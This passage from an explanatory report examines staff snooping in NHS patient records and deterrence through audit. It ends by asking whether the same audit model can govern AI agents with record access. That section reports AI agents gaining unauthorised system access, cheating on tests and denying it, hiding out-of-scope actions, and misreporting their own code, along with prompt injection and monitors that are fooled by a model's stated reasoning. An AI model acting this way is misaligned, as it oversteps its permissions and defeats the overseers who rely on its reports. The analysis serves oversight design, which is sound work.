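| Other registered professionals | 1 | 1 |
| Other staff | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

None of the 11 people dismissed was a doctor. The doctors may have done less wrong, or the panels may have treated them more gently, but the totals alone don't show which. By October dismissals had risen to 15, according to Cedar News' *NHS data breaches a 'disgrace', says health secretary* (2026).

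Relatives use a larger figure. Emma Webber, Barnaby's mother, spoke of misconduct by 150 members of staff in remarks that Manx Radio published in May. The trust counts 98 people who looked at the records of the three dead victims, and considers that about half had a legitimate reason. The two counts may not cover the same records.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) took no action over the dead victims' records, because data protection law covers only the living. The trust says it has found no evidence that staff copied or passed on anything they read. It has checked the victims' records every two weeks since the discovery, and had found no further snooping by July 2025.

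The Nottingham trust gave staff wide access to records and kept a complete log, but it had no break-the-glass prompt and apparently no routine review. Some years earlier, it had looked at detection software and decided that it produced too many results to be useful. The trust's auditors have since surveyed other NHS trusts. Every trust that had replied by July 2025 had some form of break-the-glass, and two ran checks without waiting for a complaint.

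### Southport and other British cases

University Hospitals of Liverpool Group found its snoopers much faster. It treated some of the people injured in July 2024, when an attacker killed three girls at a dance class in Southport. Within days the group ran what it calls a standard audit of access to these patients' records, according to HSJ, a trade journal for health service managers. The audit flagged 64 cases. Four of the staff involved left before the investigation, and 12 of the other 60 had a good reason to look. The remaining 48 faced discipline ranging from informal counselling to a final written warning, but none lost their job.

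The patients did not learn of the breach until May 2026, after HSJ had questioned the group. The board had first planned to tell them, but in 2025 the leadership decided against it because the news might retraumatise them. The leadership denies any cover-up. Leanne Lucas, a survivor of the attack, told HSJ that the decision to keep it from her was "a new low". Liverpool had discovered the snooping within days but took nearly two years to tell the patients. Nottingham told the families about a week after discovering its own snooping, though the discovery took 20 months. The Liverpool group did report the breach to the ICO in August 2024, but the ICO did not open its own investigation.

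More cases followed in 2026. In June a Cambridgeshire hospital began investigating after about 40 staff had opened a seriously injured child's records without good reason, according to *NHS Warns Staff Over Unauthorized Access to Patient Data* (Muncaster, 2026). In September the East Suffolk and North Essex trust suspended ten employees or took them off active duty (The News International, *Ten NHS staff suspended after unauthorised access to medical records*, 2026). The records belonged to Noah Woods, a three-year-old who had gone missing and died. The trust was still making inquiries, and *Why Were Noah Woods' NHS Records Accessed?* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes the improper access only as possible.

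The same month, a trust in Bristol was investigating access to the records of Oliver McGowan, a teenager who died in 2016 and whose death led to mandatory training for NHS staff. His parents learned that at least five employees may have opened his records since his death, according to Dean (2026), in *Investigation into NHS staff over access to teenager’s records*. Two nurses and a nursing student were under formal investigation, and a doctor who used to work there had self-reported to the medical regulator. If staff looked at the records improperly soon after he died, the trust took almost ten years to find out.

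Muncaster reports that in June 2026 the ICO cautioned a former healthcare worker who had tried to access the Princess of Wales's medical records at a private London hospital and sell them.

### Permission, motive and discovery

None of these reports describes anyone hacking into a system. In Nottingham, the software gave a curious doctor on a night shift the same access as the staff who had tried to save the victims. Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, said in July 2026 that being able to view a record is different from having a legitimate need to view it.

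Better permissions would have stopped some of the access. While reviewing who had opened the victims' records, the Nottingham trust noticed that receptionists at the hospital's main entrance had the same access as ward receptionists, including to clinical information they did not need. It has since removed their access to that information. But Shehmar argues that a hospital cannot predict everyone who will need a given patient's record.

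Curiosity appears to have been the main motive. The staff had rarely met the patients, who were in the news, and few of the reports mention anyone trying to make money. In July 2026, NHS England launched a campaign warning staff not to let curiosity end their careers. The clearest exceptions are the attempt to sell the Princess of Wales's records and the American case described earlier, which began with a caller offering a lawyer.

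The evidence on motive is weak. Hospitals mostly infer motive from who the patient was, and staff who might lose their jobs have reason to make their motives sound innocent. Concern can also be hard to separate from curiosity, as with the Hennepin office worker who said they were worried about the paramedics.

Outside pressure usually led to the discovery. The bereaved families' solicitor started the search in Nottingham, and two survivors' solicitors widened it. Liverpool's hospital group ran its own audit, but the timing suggests that the attack prompted it, and the patients learned the result only because journalists asked. The National Data Guardian, an official who champions the confidentiality of health records, reports in *The difficult reality of inappropriate access to health and care records* (2026) that detection in England more generally often depends on a patient raising a concern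 or a colleague noticing something.

### Relatives, colleagues and neighbours

Everyday snooping probably looks quite different. The Nottingham trust's data protection officer had been telling its audit committee about unauthorised access since at least 2023, well before the families' solicitor got involved. Shehmar notes that many of those incidents involved one employee opening one record, such as a family member's. Others involved more people.

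Some unjustified access is more a short cut than prying. The trust's checklist for investigators gives the example of an employee who opens their own or a close relative's record to see whether a hospital has made an appointment. It classes this as a minor breach and suggests retraining and a recorded conversation about the consequences of doing it again.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of snoopers' targets, so the share who are acquaintances is unknown, though indirect signs suggest it is large. NHS England's list of warning signs, described in the previous section, has several entries for people the user may know but only one for well-known people. The applicant in *I v. Finland* suspected her own colleagues. Most hospital staff also know far more of their hospital's patients personally than they see on the news.

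Snooping by an acquaintance can also do more damage. A stranger who reads a singer's chart may do nothing with it, but a former partner could use an address or a psychiatric history to find, embarrass or threaten the patient. The National Data Guardian became concerned about the issue partly because a victim of a malicious breach contacted her. The misuse of their information had caused the victim and their family considerable distress. Her account leaves out who did it and how they knew the victim. ProPublica published its list of celebrity cases alongside an article whose headline says that small-scale violations often cause the most harm.

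### A biased sample

Famous patients are overrepresented among known cases of snooping, because hospitals check their logs more closely. Suppose staff at a group of hospitals snoop 1,000 times in a year, 50 times on famous patients and 950 times on people they know. If the hospitals detect 80% of the snooping on famous patients but only 2% of the rest, they will find 40 cases involving famous patients and 19 involving other people. Famous patients would be the victims in about two-thirds of the known cases but only 5% of all cases. These numbers are invented, but any large difference in detection rates would have a similar effect.

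Press coverage distorts the picture further. A journalist is unlikely to write about a clerk who looked up a cousin, and ProPublica chose to list high-profile cases, so its list cannot show how common such cases are. Incidents with many snoopers are also easier to notice. If 40 people open one child's chart, somebody may talk. If a single employee reads a neighbour's chart and keeps quiet, the only evidence is a log entry that nobody has a reason to read.

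The number of people caught is an equally poor guide to the total. In the Norwegian survey mentioned earlier, 17.6% of respondents admitted having snooped at least once. If the same were true of the Nottingham trust's 19,000 employees, more than 3,000 would have snooped. The trust had disciplined 25 people over the dead victims' records by May 2026. The comparison is rough, since the survey was small and old, and not everyone at the trust can open charts. Still, so wide a gap suggests that most snoopers never appear in any list of cases.

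The sample may also misrepresent the usual punishment. Liverpool disciplined 48 people before its case became public and dismissed none of them. Nottingham dismissed 11 of the first 25 people it punished, while a public inquiry was under way. Publicity may have made Nottingham stricter, but the misconduct at the two trusts may also have differed, and two trusts are too few to tell.

Even a thorough investigation of a famous case will miss some people. Like the curious nurse on the patient's own ward in the previous section, anyone in Nottingham who snooped after helping to treat a victim could well have been counted among the 50 people whose access the trust considered legitimate.

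## Does the prospect of review stop people from looking?

The prospect of review could reduce snooping in two ways. General deterrence keeps people from looking at all, because they fear getting caught. Correction stops someone who has already looked from doing it again. There is fairly good evidence that correction works, at least for the same patient's chart. The evidence for general deterrence is much weaker. Hospitals need deterrence more, though, because correction starts only after the first breach.

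### A trial of same-day emails

The main study of correction is *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022). Between January and July 2018, the monitoring system at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 professional medical staff for opening patients' records. None was on the team treating the patient or had permission to look, and the researchers say all the accesses later proved to be real breaches.

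The centre emailed 219 of these people on the night of the access and sent nothing to the other 225. It disciplined all of them, but only after the trial was over.

MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, includes a sample of the email. It was much more alarming than a reminder of the rules. It named the patient and the date of the access, said that the privacy office was investigating a potential breach, and gave the recipient five days to answer questions.

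| | Email | No email |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 219 | 225 |
| Staff who snooped again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further breaches | 4 | 326 |
| Further breaches involving the same patient | 4 | 313 |
| Average breaches per person, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

The email group was 95% less likely than the other group to snoop again. Its four repeat breaches came between 20 and 70 days after the first. In the other group, 27% of the repeats came within ten days and 17% after more than 90 days.

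### How far to trust the result

It is unclear whether the trial was randomized. The journal article calls it nonrandomized but also says the centre selected the email group at random, and the registry entry calls the trial randomized. The article doesn't explain how the centre made the selection or compare the two groups' jobs, so a reader can't check whether the groups were alike at the start. The article's description of the statistics also mentions a comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs, which has nothing to do with the trial and presumably came from another paper.

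Nick Culbertson, one of the three researchers, had a commercial interest in the result. He was chief executive and co-founder of Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The registry lists Protenus as the trial's lead sponsor, and the company promoted the finding in *On-the-Spot Intervention 95% Effective in Reducing Healthcare Employees’ Unauthorized Access to PHI* (2022).

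The registry also lists the main outcome as breaches within 12 weeks of the first one, while the article counts them until the end of July. This makes little difference, because leaving out the 56 repeat breaches that came after 90 days still leaves 270 in the group without emails and four in the group that received them. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance or to a modest difference between the groups.

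The gap is harder to interpret, because 313 of the 326 repeats in the group without emails involved the same patient as before. Many of these people were probably following somebody they knew, for instance by checking a relative's test results as they came in. The centre forbids staff to open the records of relatives, friends or colleagues without written authorisation, but some staff may not have known that. The email may have stopped them by explaining the rule rather than by frightening them. Others may have then obtained authorisation, so their later visits would no longer count as breaches.

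Only 13 repeats involved a different patient, all of them in the group without emails. Between one and 13 people were responsible, which is somewhere from less than half a per cent to 6% of the group. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether somebody caught reading one chart will leave other charts alone. It also counted only the breaches that the monitoring system flagged, so it would have missed anyone who switched to a colleague's log-in.

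The trial can't measure general deterrence, because everyone in it had already looked. But the group without emails offers a hint. They worked at a hospital with a privacy policy and a monitoring system, and 40% of them looked again. Having heard nothing after the first time, they may have concluded that nobody was checking.

### Does anyone hold back for fear of review?

Hospitals try to deter staff from snooping. Calderdale and Huddersfield NHS Foundation Trust's *A reminder to think twice before looking at healthcare records* warns staff that the trust regularly audits its systems and can see what they viewed, how often and when. It also warns of a possible large fine and criminal record. Nobody seems to have tested whether notices like this reduce snooping.

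Surveys can show only what people say they would do. In *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, Kuo, Talley and Cheng (2019) analysed 303 questionnaires from a large medical centre in Taiwan. Staff rated statements such as "If I don't follow EMR privacy policies, I will be penalized" on a seven-point scale. Those who thought punishment more certain or more severe were more likely to say they intended to follow the policy.

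This is weak evidence about behaviour. The researchers surveyed units that were willing to take part, and department coordinators handed out and collected the questionnaires. The answers were anonymous, but few hospital employees would write that they intend to break the privacy policy. Conscientious people may also be more likely to believe that their employer punishes offenders, which would produce the same pattern without any deterrence. Kuo and colleagues note that earlier studies of deterrence in information security had mixed results.

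The Norwegian survey mentioned earlier comes closer to measuring actual behaviour, because staff reported what they had done. Some admitted that the log had kept them from reading something they needed for work, and more than three times as many admitted to snooping.

Warning screens ought to deter better than a general notice, since users see them just before looking. Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing users who see a warning with similar users who don't. The closest evidence is the before-and-after count from Porto, which is ambiguous because openings fell relative to the number of reports on file but rose in absolute terms. The model by Yan and colleagues doesn't settle this either, because how snoopers respond to warnings is one of its assumptions.

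A trial would be fairly easy to run. A hospital could show the warning on a random half of the charts it considers sensitive, then compare how many people open charts in each half without a treatment relationship with the patient. It would have to count openings the same way in both halves, because a hospital that introduces warnings and better monitoring together may detect more snooping even as the true amount falls.

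### Expected sanction

Deterrence theory, which comes from criminology, assumes that people weigh what they gain from an offence against the punishment they risk. By this theory, a rational snooper opens a record only if the gain is greater than the expected sanction, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by the size of the penalty.

A mild penalty can deter snooping better than a severe one if it is much more likely. Suppose a nurse values satisfying her curiosity about a patient at 5, a reprimand at −20 and losing her job at −1,000. If the hospital dismisses one snooper in 1,000, her expected penalty is 1, so she looks. If it instead reprimands half of all snoopers, her expected penalty is 10, so she doesn't.

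Delay weakens a penalty further, because people care less about what may happen in a few years than about tomorrow. If a penalty keeps a share *d* of its weight for each year of delay, then after *t* years the expected sanction is

*pSd*<sup>*t*</sup>.

Nottingham's hospital trust announced its first dismissals almost three years after the snooping. If the nurse halves the weight she gives a penalty for each year of delay, a dismissal three years away counts as 125 instead of 1,000. The chance of dismissal would then have to be above 4% to deter her, compared with 0.5% if the hospital acted at once. Some of the delays in Bristol may be longer, since Dean describes a trust there investigating access to the records of a patient who died in 2016.

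The nurse doesn't know *p*, so she acts on her guess. She may base it on what happened to colleagues or to her the last time she looked. If the hospital responds slowly, she comes to think looking is safe, even if she is eventually caught. The same-day email had the opposite effect because recipients learned within hours that the hospital had noticed.

The research that Kuo and colleagues review partly supports this reasoning. A meta-analysis by Pratt and colleagues found that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, especially for white-collar offences such as fraud and tax violations. Researchers have rarely studied the effect of the speed of punishment, so the argument about delay rests more on theory than on evidence.

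Hospitals and the NHS have mostly announced harsher penalties, perhaps because these are quicker to arrange than better detection. SC Media's *NHS staff warned of jail time for unauthorized patient data access* (2026) describes a July campaign that threatened offenders with prosecution and the loss of their jobs and professional accreditation. In September, *NHS Staff who Snoop on Patient Records face Immediate Suspension* (Manga, 2026) reported a "zero-tolerance" crackdown under which staff face suspension as soon as they are suspected.

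Immediate suspension is a faster penalty, but it also falls on innocent people. If the Nottingham trust had immediately suspended everyone in the log who had opened the dead victims' records, more than half of those suspended would have been innocent. A same-day email asking for an explanation is nearly as fast and does much less damage when the suspicion is mistaken.

### Reports and prosecutions in Britain

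The British figures suggest that prosecution is unlikely. According to ICO's *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026), the regulator received and assessed more than 300 reports from health organisations of unauthorised access between 1 January and mid-October 2026. The regulator has prosecuted 16 health care staff in the past ten years for unlawfully obtaining personal data.

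Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, cites HSJ's finding that the ICO received more than 1,400 such reports between 2019 and June 2026. Each report presumably involves at least one snooper, and some involve dozens. The 16 prosecutions also cover a longer period, so the ICO has probably prosecuted at most about 1% of reported snoopers. Police can also bring cases under the Computer Misuse Act, but a snooper is more likely to lose their job than to appear in court.

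These figures can't show how likely a snooper is to be caught, because nobody knows how many people snoop unnoticed. The figures also don't show how many of the reported staff lost their jobs.

The number of reports can't show whether deterrence is working either. The 2026 figure is equivalent to about 380 reports a year, roughly twice the average since 2019. Staff may be snooping more, but hospitals may also be checking more logs after the Nottingham case, or reporting incidents they would once have handled quietly. NHS England told trusts in July to consider reporting every case of unlawful access. Effective deterrence would eventually reduce the number of reports, but the number would also fall if hospitals stopped checking their logs.

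Snooping's share of all breaches is also hard to interpret, because it would rise in a year with fewer hacks even if employees snooped just as often. Human Resources Director's *Privacy Commissioner flags lack of systems to stop 'creepy' employee snooping* (2026) attributes a quarter of New Zealand's privacy breaches, across all kinds of organisations, to snooping employees. Jiang and colleagues cite a similar share for breaches of patient information.

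The ICO thinks snooping is rare. In its *Curiosity is not an excuse* (2026), chief executive Paul Arnold writes that the vast majority of staff take confidentiality extremely seriously, but that recent cases point to a worrying trend. He sees the problem as mainly cultural. Snooping may be rare as a share of all the times staff open a chart, but the reports are not evidence of that, because they leave out any snooping that hospitals miss.

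On 12 November 2026, Arnold wrote to more than 200 senior leaders of health organisations across the UK. He asked each of them to confirm personally that their organisation controls who can see records, monitors effectively for suspicious access, makes sure staff know the rules and the consequences, and acts promptly when something goes wrong. Leaders who have not reviewed these arrangements in the past six months have three months to do so. The ICO will use the replies to decide what to do next.

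The letter addresses the chance of detection as well as the penalty, and it makes a named person answerable if nobody reads the logs. But it relies on leaders' own assurances. The four Norwegian trusts that neglected their log checks all had written procedures, and their chief executives could have sent a reassuring reply. Hospitals would have found it harder to reply with a formality if the letter had asked how many alerts they received in the previous month and how many somebody investigated.

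### Alerts that nobody examines

*Understanding inappropriate access to health and care records by staff* (National Data Guardian, 2026) introduces a report by the National Data Guardian's office on why staff continue to snoop on health and social care records in England. The office held interviews and workshops with information governance staff and Caldicott Guardians, and grouped what they said into nine themes covering behavioural, cultural, organisational and technical factors. It didn't aim to reach definitive conclusions or make recommendations.

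The method is well suited to studying what happens inside organisations after an alert. It is less suited to explaining why people snoop, because the participants manage cases of snooping and may know only the reasons snoopers gave them. It also can't measure how often snooping happens, and the National Data Guardian says the scale of the problem remains unknown.

Organisations often lack the staff to investigate the alerts their software produces. Information governance and human resources teams also often have different priorities when they handle a breach. A privacy officer may want to tell the patient quickly and prevent a repeat, for example, while a personnel manager has to give the employee a fair hearing and may worry about losing a nurse from an understaffed ward.

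Both problems reduce the expected sanction, because punishment depends on a chain of steps. Suppose a hospital's software flags 60% of snooping, staff examine 10% of the alerts, reviewers correctly identify 70% of the snooping they examine, and managers dismiss 25% of those people. The chance of dismissal is

0.6 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.25 ≈ 1%.

For the nurse in the earlier example, the expected penalty would then be about 10 if dismissal were immediate, enough to deter her, but only 1.3 if it came after three years. The hospital could deter her by acting faster, or by examining 40% of the alerts instead of 10%. Better software would help much less. Even if it flagged every case of snooping, the expected penalty from the delayed dismissal would rise only to about 2.2.

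The National Data Guardian argues that snooping is a systemic problem, not just the work of a few "bad apples". She also doubts that a single response can suit every case, since the circumstances vary. Her doubt is hard to reconcile with a zero-tolerance policy. If managers think the only available penalty is too harsh for someone who looked up their own appointment, they may do nothing, which makes even a minor penalty unlikely.

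### Patients as auditors

If patients can see who has opened their records, they can act as extra reviewers without the hospital hiring more staff. They know things that no hospital database contains, such as the name of a former partner or of a neighbour who works in the billing office. This knowledge is most useful against snooping by acquaintances, which hospitals are worst at detecting.

Patients Know Best already notifies patients of overrides automatically, and Australia's national system does so on request. A notification alerts patients sooner than a log would, because most people won't check a log unless they already suspect something.

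The evidence that patients make good auditors is indirect. Patients prompted most of the few log checks at the four Norwegian trusts, and relatives' solicitors started the search in Nottingham. But nobody seems to have measured whether staff snoop less when patients can see the log.

At least one English trust, Mersey Care (2023), has told its staff that patients could now review access to their GP records, and asked them to be "mindful of the transparency". A snooper who knows the patient has particular reason to worry, because the patient might immediately recognise a name that an auditor, used to seeing it, may skip over.

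Hospital patients in England usually have to ask to find out who has opened their records. NHS England's *Guidance for patients and service users* tells worried patients to contact the organisation that treats them, or its patient advice service, data protection officer or Caldicott Guardian. *If you're worried creeps, voyeurs, or ghouls have snooped*, from the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, suggests also writing to the hospital's chief executive, because that makes the matter harder to resolve quietly. It suggests asking whether the hospital records every access and whether anyone opened the patient's record in particular months.

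medConfidential wants patients to see the audit trail without having to ask. In *NHS England makes another privacy mess (and will hide abuses from patients)*, it accuses NHS England of refusing to show patients the trail, and says that the health department considered informing patients in 2024 and decided against it. In *NHS England has sided with creeps against their victims (again)*, it adds that most victims lack the evidence for a legal complaint and won't get it unless the police are already involved. The tone is hostile, but the applicant in *I v. Finland* also had difficulty getting evidence, and the European Court of Human Rights thought this was unfair to her.

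Showing patients the access logs has drawbacks too. The Nottingham trust had to ask 164 people why they had opened three survivors' records. A patient who finds dozens of unfamiliar names can't tell which of them were involved in their care, so hospitals would have to answer many questions about legitimate access. Showing employees' names could put some of them at risk from violent patients, and a controlling partner might read a patient's notifications. A log could list job titles and departments first and give names on request, though this would make it harder for the patient to spot an acquaintance.

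Young children, people with dementia and patients who have died can't check the access log themselves, and the relatives they depend on may not be able to see it. This gap is serious for patients who have died, because several of the best-known British cases involved them.

### A secret cannot be unread

Even perfect detection would come too late for a patient whose secret a colleague has already read. The hospital can discipline the colleague, but the patient still has to work beside somebody who knows. The National Data Guardian adds that people who don't trust the health service to keep their information confidential may withhold details that staff need to treat them safely.

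The usual reply is that refusing access can also do irreversible harm, since a doctor who can't see an unconscious patient's allergies may kill him. If both errors are permanent, permanence alone can't settle the matter, and a hospital has to compare how likely and how serious each error is, as in the model in the second section.

The reply is convincing for the emergency doctor, but it doesn't justify most of the access that hospitals allow. A receptionist at the main entrance doesn't need clinical notes to save a patient. The case for restricting access is even clearer when a patient has died, because refusal can no longer delay that person's treatment. Pathologists, coroners and staff who review deaths still need the records, but they can usually wait an hour for approval. A hospital could therefore lock these records soon after death and give access to named people, with an override for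 the rare case where a relative's urgent treatment depends on them.

Fast review can also limit the damage. A chart keeps growing, so someone who returns to it learns something new each time. In the email trial, staff who received no email returned to the same patient's chart 313 times in up to seven months, while staff who received one returned four times. Early discovery also gives the hospital a chance to stop the reader from passing on the information, and to warn the patient if the reader may be a danger to them. None of this helps if the hospital finds the log entry two years later, or finds it promptly but doesn't tell the patient.

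## Which conditions of the hospital model hold for an AI agent?

Granting access first and reviewing it later depends on five conditions. The hospital must know who opened a chart, the log must be complete and include usable reasons, review must keep pace with access, sanctions must change behaviour, and the harm must be limited or reversible. Hospitals meet these conditions imperfectly even for their own staff. With an AI agent, the log can be much fuller and a correction can spread much further. But it is often harder to tell who was responsible, and a weekly review comes far too late.

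| Condition | Hospital employee | AI agent | Agent compared with employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Usually one account per person | May work under a doctor's name or a shared account | Weaker, unless the log names both the agent and the person it acts for |
| Complete log with usable reasons | Shows openings; reasons are often vague | Can show every step; stated reasons may be false | Stronger on completeness, no better on reasons |
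| Review that keeps pace | Slow in many hospitals | Up to thousands of times more to review | Weaker |
| Sanction that changes behaviour | Reprimand or dismissal, often late | Loss of access or retraining; liability for the deployer | Weaker as a deterrent, stronger as a correction |
| Limited or reversible harm | Cannot forget what they read; opens few charts | May keep nothing; can open a great many charts | Less harm per chart, possibly more in total |

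### Why would an agent open the wrong chart?

A nurse who snoops is usually curious about somebody, whereas an agent is more likely to open the wrong chart because it takes its task too far, makes a mistake, or follows an instruction someone planted in the text it reads.

Suppose Dr Shah, a cardiologist, asks an agent to prepare summaries for Thursday's clinic, and Martin Webb is on the list. His referral letter mentions that his father had heart trouble. The agent finds the father's chart in the same system and reads it to complete the family history, although the father is not Dr Shah's patient and she did not ask for his chart. The agent could also open the chart of another Martin Webb by mistake. Or, if a document in Webb's file contained an instruction to collect other patients' records, the agent could follow it, a problem security researchers call prompt injection.

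Most of the evidence on how agents go wrong comes from software and security work, not from hospitals. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. It blamed the models' biased reasoning about whether the systems were real and their recklessness in narrowly pursuing a task. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the task.

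Agents also cheat on ordinary work, at very different rates. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, showed that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. These rates can't predict how often an agent in a hospital would open a chart without need, because that is a different behavior from cheating on a test.

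Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. Software sorted them into overlapping categories. Overeagerness accounted for 43.4% of the reports, unauthorised access for 6.6%, and "excessive exploration", which sounds closest to curiosity, for 2.3%. Nobody has verified the reports, and they cover only what users noticed and chose to post.

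Planted instructions were a threat to every model tested in one large contest. Gray Swan announced in March 2026 that 464 people had made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and that none "came out clean".

Most of NHS England's warning signs concern patients whom an employee might know or have heard of. An agent has no neighbours, relatives or colleagues, so an auditor would do better to check whether it needed each chart for its task. The warning signs still matter when a doctor uses an agent to snoop on a neighbour, but to catch that, the auditor has to know who gave the instruction.

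### Attribution

Software can connect to an EHR in three main ways, and an agent can use any of them.

An AI agent can work inside a clinician's logged-in session and open charts much as the clinician would. It can have a service account, which belongs to a piece of software rather than a person. Or it can use a token to request data through an interface such as FHIR, HL7's standard for exchanging health records. A token is a digital pass that specifies what the software may read and when the pass expires. Depending on how the hospital sets it up, a token can cover a single patient, everything a particular user may see, or work the software does with no user present.

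The table shows how the log entry might read if Dr Shah's agent opened the father's chart by each route. The agent's name is invented, and real systems differ in what they record.

| Route | Possible log entry | What the auditor still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's session | Dr Shah opened the chart | Whether she or the agent opened it |
| Service account | CLINIC-PREP opened the chart | Whose request led to it |
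| Token tied to a user | Dr Shah opened the chart through CLINIC-PREP | Whether she asked for this chart |

Having the agent act in the clinician's session is the worst of these options for an auditor. It resembles the borrowed passwords at two of the Norwegian trusts, where the log recorded the wrong person. Dr Shah could face a disciplinary interview about a chart that the agent opened and she has never seen. A doctor who did snoop could also blame the agent, and the auditor could not use the log to disprove it.

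A service account avoids this confusion but doesn't show which person made the request. If 40 doctors share the account CLINIC-PREP, the auditor can't tell from the log which of them made a request, and needs a separate record of who asked for what. A token tied to a user can identify both the user and the agent, but only if the hospital's system stores both names. HL7's minimum record of an override includes the user and the system that released the chart, but it has no separate item for software that acts on the user's behalf.

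Even a perfect log entry would not settle who was responsible for an agent's actions. A nurse who opens a chart out of curiosity is at fault, but when an agent opens one it shouldn't, the fault may lie with the doctor who gave a vague instruction, the hospital that granted the access, the vendor that built the agent, the company that trained the model or an outsider who planted an instruction. To tell which, an auditor would need to know which version of the model was running, what instructions it had received and which rules applied. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) note in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a log can record an agent's actions without recording the version of the policy that allowed them.

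Specialists regard the problem as unsolved. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. It ranks frameworks for managing and auditing agents' permissions third in importance among priorities for AI security. Some of its authors have a commercial interest in that conclusion, including one who co-founded a company that makes monitoring tools for agents.

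### A complete log with usable reasons

An agent can leave a much more complete record than a nurse can. The hospital's log shows that Clare Hughes opened Webb's chart, but not what she was thinking, what she noticed or whom she told. An agent's software can store the instruction it received, every request it made, every response it got and its written reasoning about what to do next.

The instruction is especially valuable because it records the purpose of the access in writing beforehand. When auditors review staff access, they spend much of their effort guessing from appointments, rosters and working groups why someone opened a chart. Dr Shah's request was to prepare for Thursday's clinic, so an auditor can compare the charts the agent opened with the clinic list and see at once that the father is not on it.

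The agent's own explanations are much less reliable. In July 2026 Anthropic described its security incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After a fuller investigation, Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote.

Asking the agent afterwards may not help either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated on security tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the AI evaluator METR, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its intended scope and took steps to hide what it was doing. METR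 set out to collect incidents of this kind, so these figures don't show how often they occur.

False explanations can also mislead a careful human reader. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming some runs by Claude Fable 5.2 that an automated grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanations made the grader's verdicts look wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code, and that the difference affected what the code did.

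People invent reasons too, and the override menus in Norway encouraged them to pick one without thinking. But a nurse's one-word excuse is easy to recognise as uninformative. An agent can write a fluent paragraph on why a father's medical history matters to a cardiac referral. The paragraph may be medically sound and still not show that the agent was allowed to read the chart. Shi and DiFranzo warn about systems that both take an action and write the explanation used to justify it.

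An auditor should check an agent's reasons against evidence that the agent didn't produce, such as the instruction it was given, the clinic list and the record of what it opened. In a well-built system, this evidence would be better than any evidence hospitals have about their staff.

If the fuller log stores everything the agent read, it contains a second copy of parts of each chart, so the hospital has to restrict and audit access to the log as well.

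### Review that keeps pace

Suppose a clerk opens 50 charts a day, five days a week, and an agent opens 50,000 a day, seven days a week. Both start work on a Monday with the same misunderstanding, so 1% of the charts they open are unnecessary. The hospital reviews the log a week later.

| | Clerk | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Charts opened before the review | 250 | 350,000 |
| Charts opened without need | 2 or 3 | 3,500 |
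| Time to check every opening, at 15 minutes each | 62.5 hours | 87,500 hours |

To check all the agent's work every week, the hospital would need nearly 2,200 full-time reviewers. The delay is as much of a problem as the workload. If an agent opens *r* charts a day, a share *e* of them without need, and the hospital reviews the log every *T* days, the number of needless openings before anyone looks is

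*reT*.

If *r* grows a thousandfold, *T* has to shrink a thousandfold to keep the number of needless openings the same. The hospital would have to review the agent's log after every 250 charts, or about every seven minutes, to hold the agent to the clerk's two or three needless openings.

Agents do have one feature that makes review easier. Different employees snoop for different reasons, so finding one of them says little about the rest. An agent's needless openings are more likely to have a common cause, and a reviewer who finds one can search the log for others like it. The chance that a random sample of *n* openings includes at least one needless one is

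1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *e* is 1%, a sample of 300 openings has a 95% chance of including at least one needless one. Checking 300 takes 75 hours, or about a week's work for two people. Random checks are therefore a reasonable way to find a common fault in an agent, though they are nearly useless against rare snooping by staff. They are less useful for rare faults in an agent, because if only one opening in 10,000 is needless, the same chance requires a sample of about 30,000. The reviewer also has to recognise a needless opening, and might not recognise the opening of the father's chart as one.

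Software can review far more records than people can. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of what its models did, using Claude to examine the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The search found no other cases as serious. But the fourth incident dated from January 2026, and Anthropic's first search, in July, had missed it. The company found it only after coming across another set of transcripts in August. That delay of seven months was shorter than Nottingham's 20, but an agent opening 50,000 charts a day could open more than ten million in that time.

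Automated reviewers also miss things. UK AISI, the institute that tested the five models, used a language model to look for cheating and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed its most worrying incident because the monitor relied on the model's reasoning, which described the environment as simulated. Hospital review software that relies on an agent's stated reasons could make the same mistake thousands of times a day.

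A more thorough audit can find much more misuse. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) individually audited 1,518 runs in which 22 models attempted security exercises. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating. He reports that an earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a benchmark of such exercises. Differences in the models and in what each audit counted may explain part of the gap, but a hospital that finds very little misuse should still check how thorough its audits are.

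### A sanction that changes behaviour

The threat of dismissal can deter a nurse, but an agent has no job, licence or income to lose. The sanctions HIPAA requires apply to a hospital's workforce, and the British offences described earlier depend on a person's state of mind.

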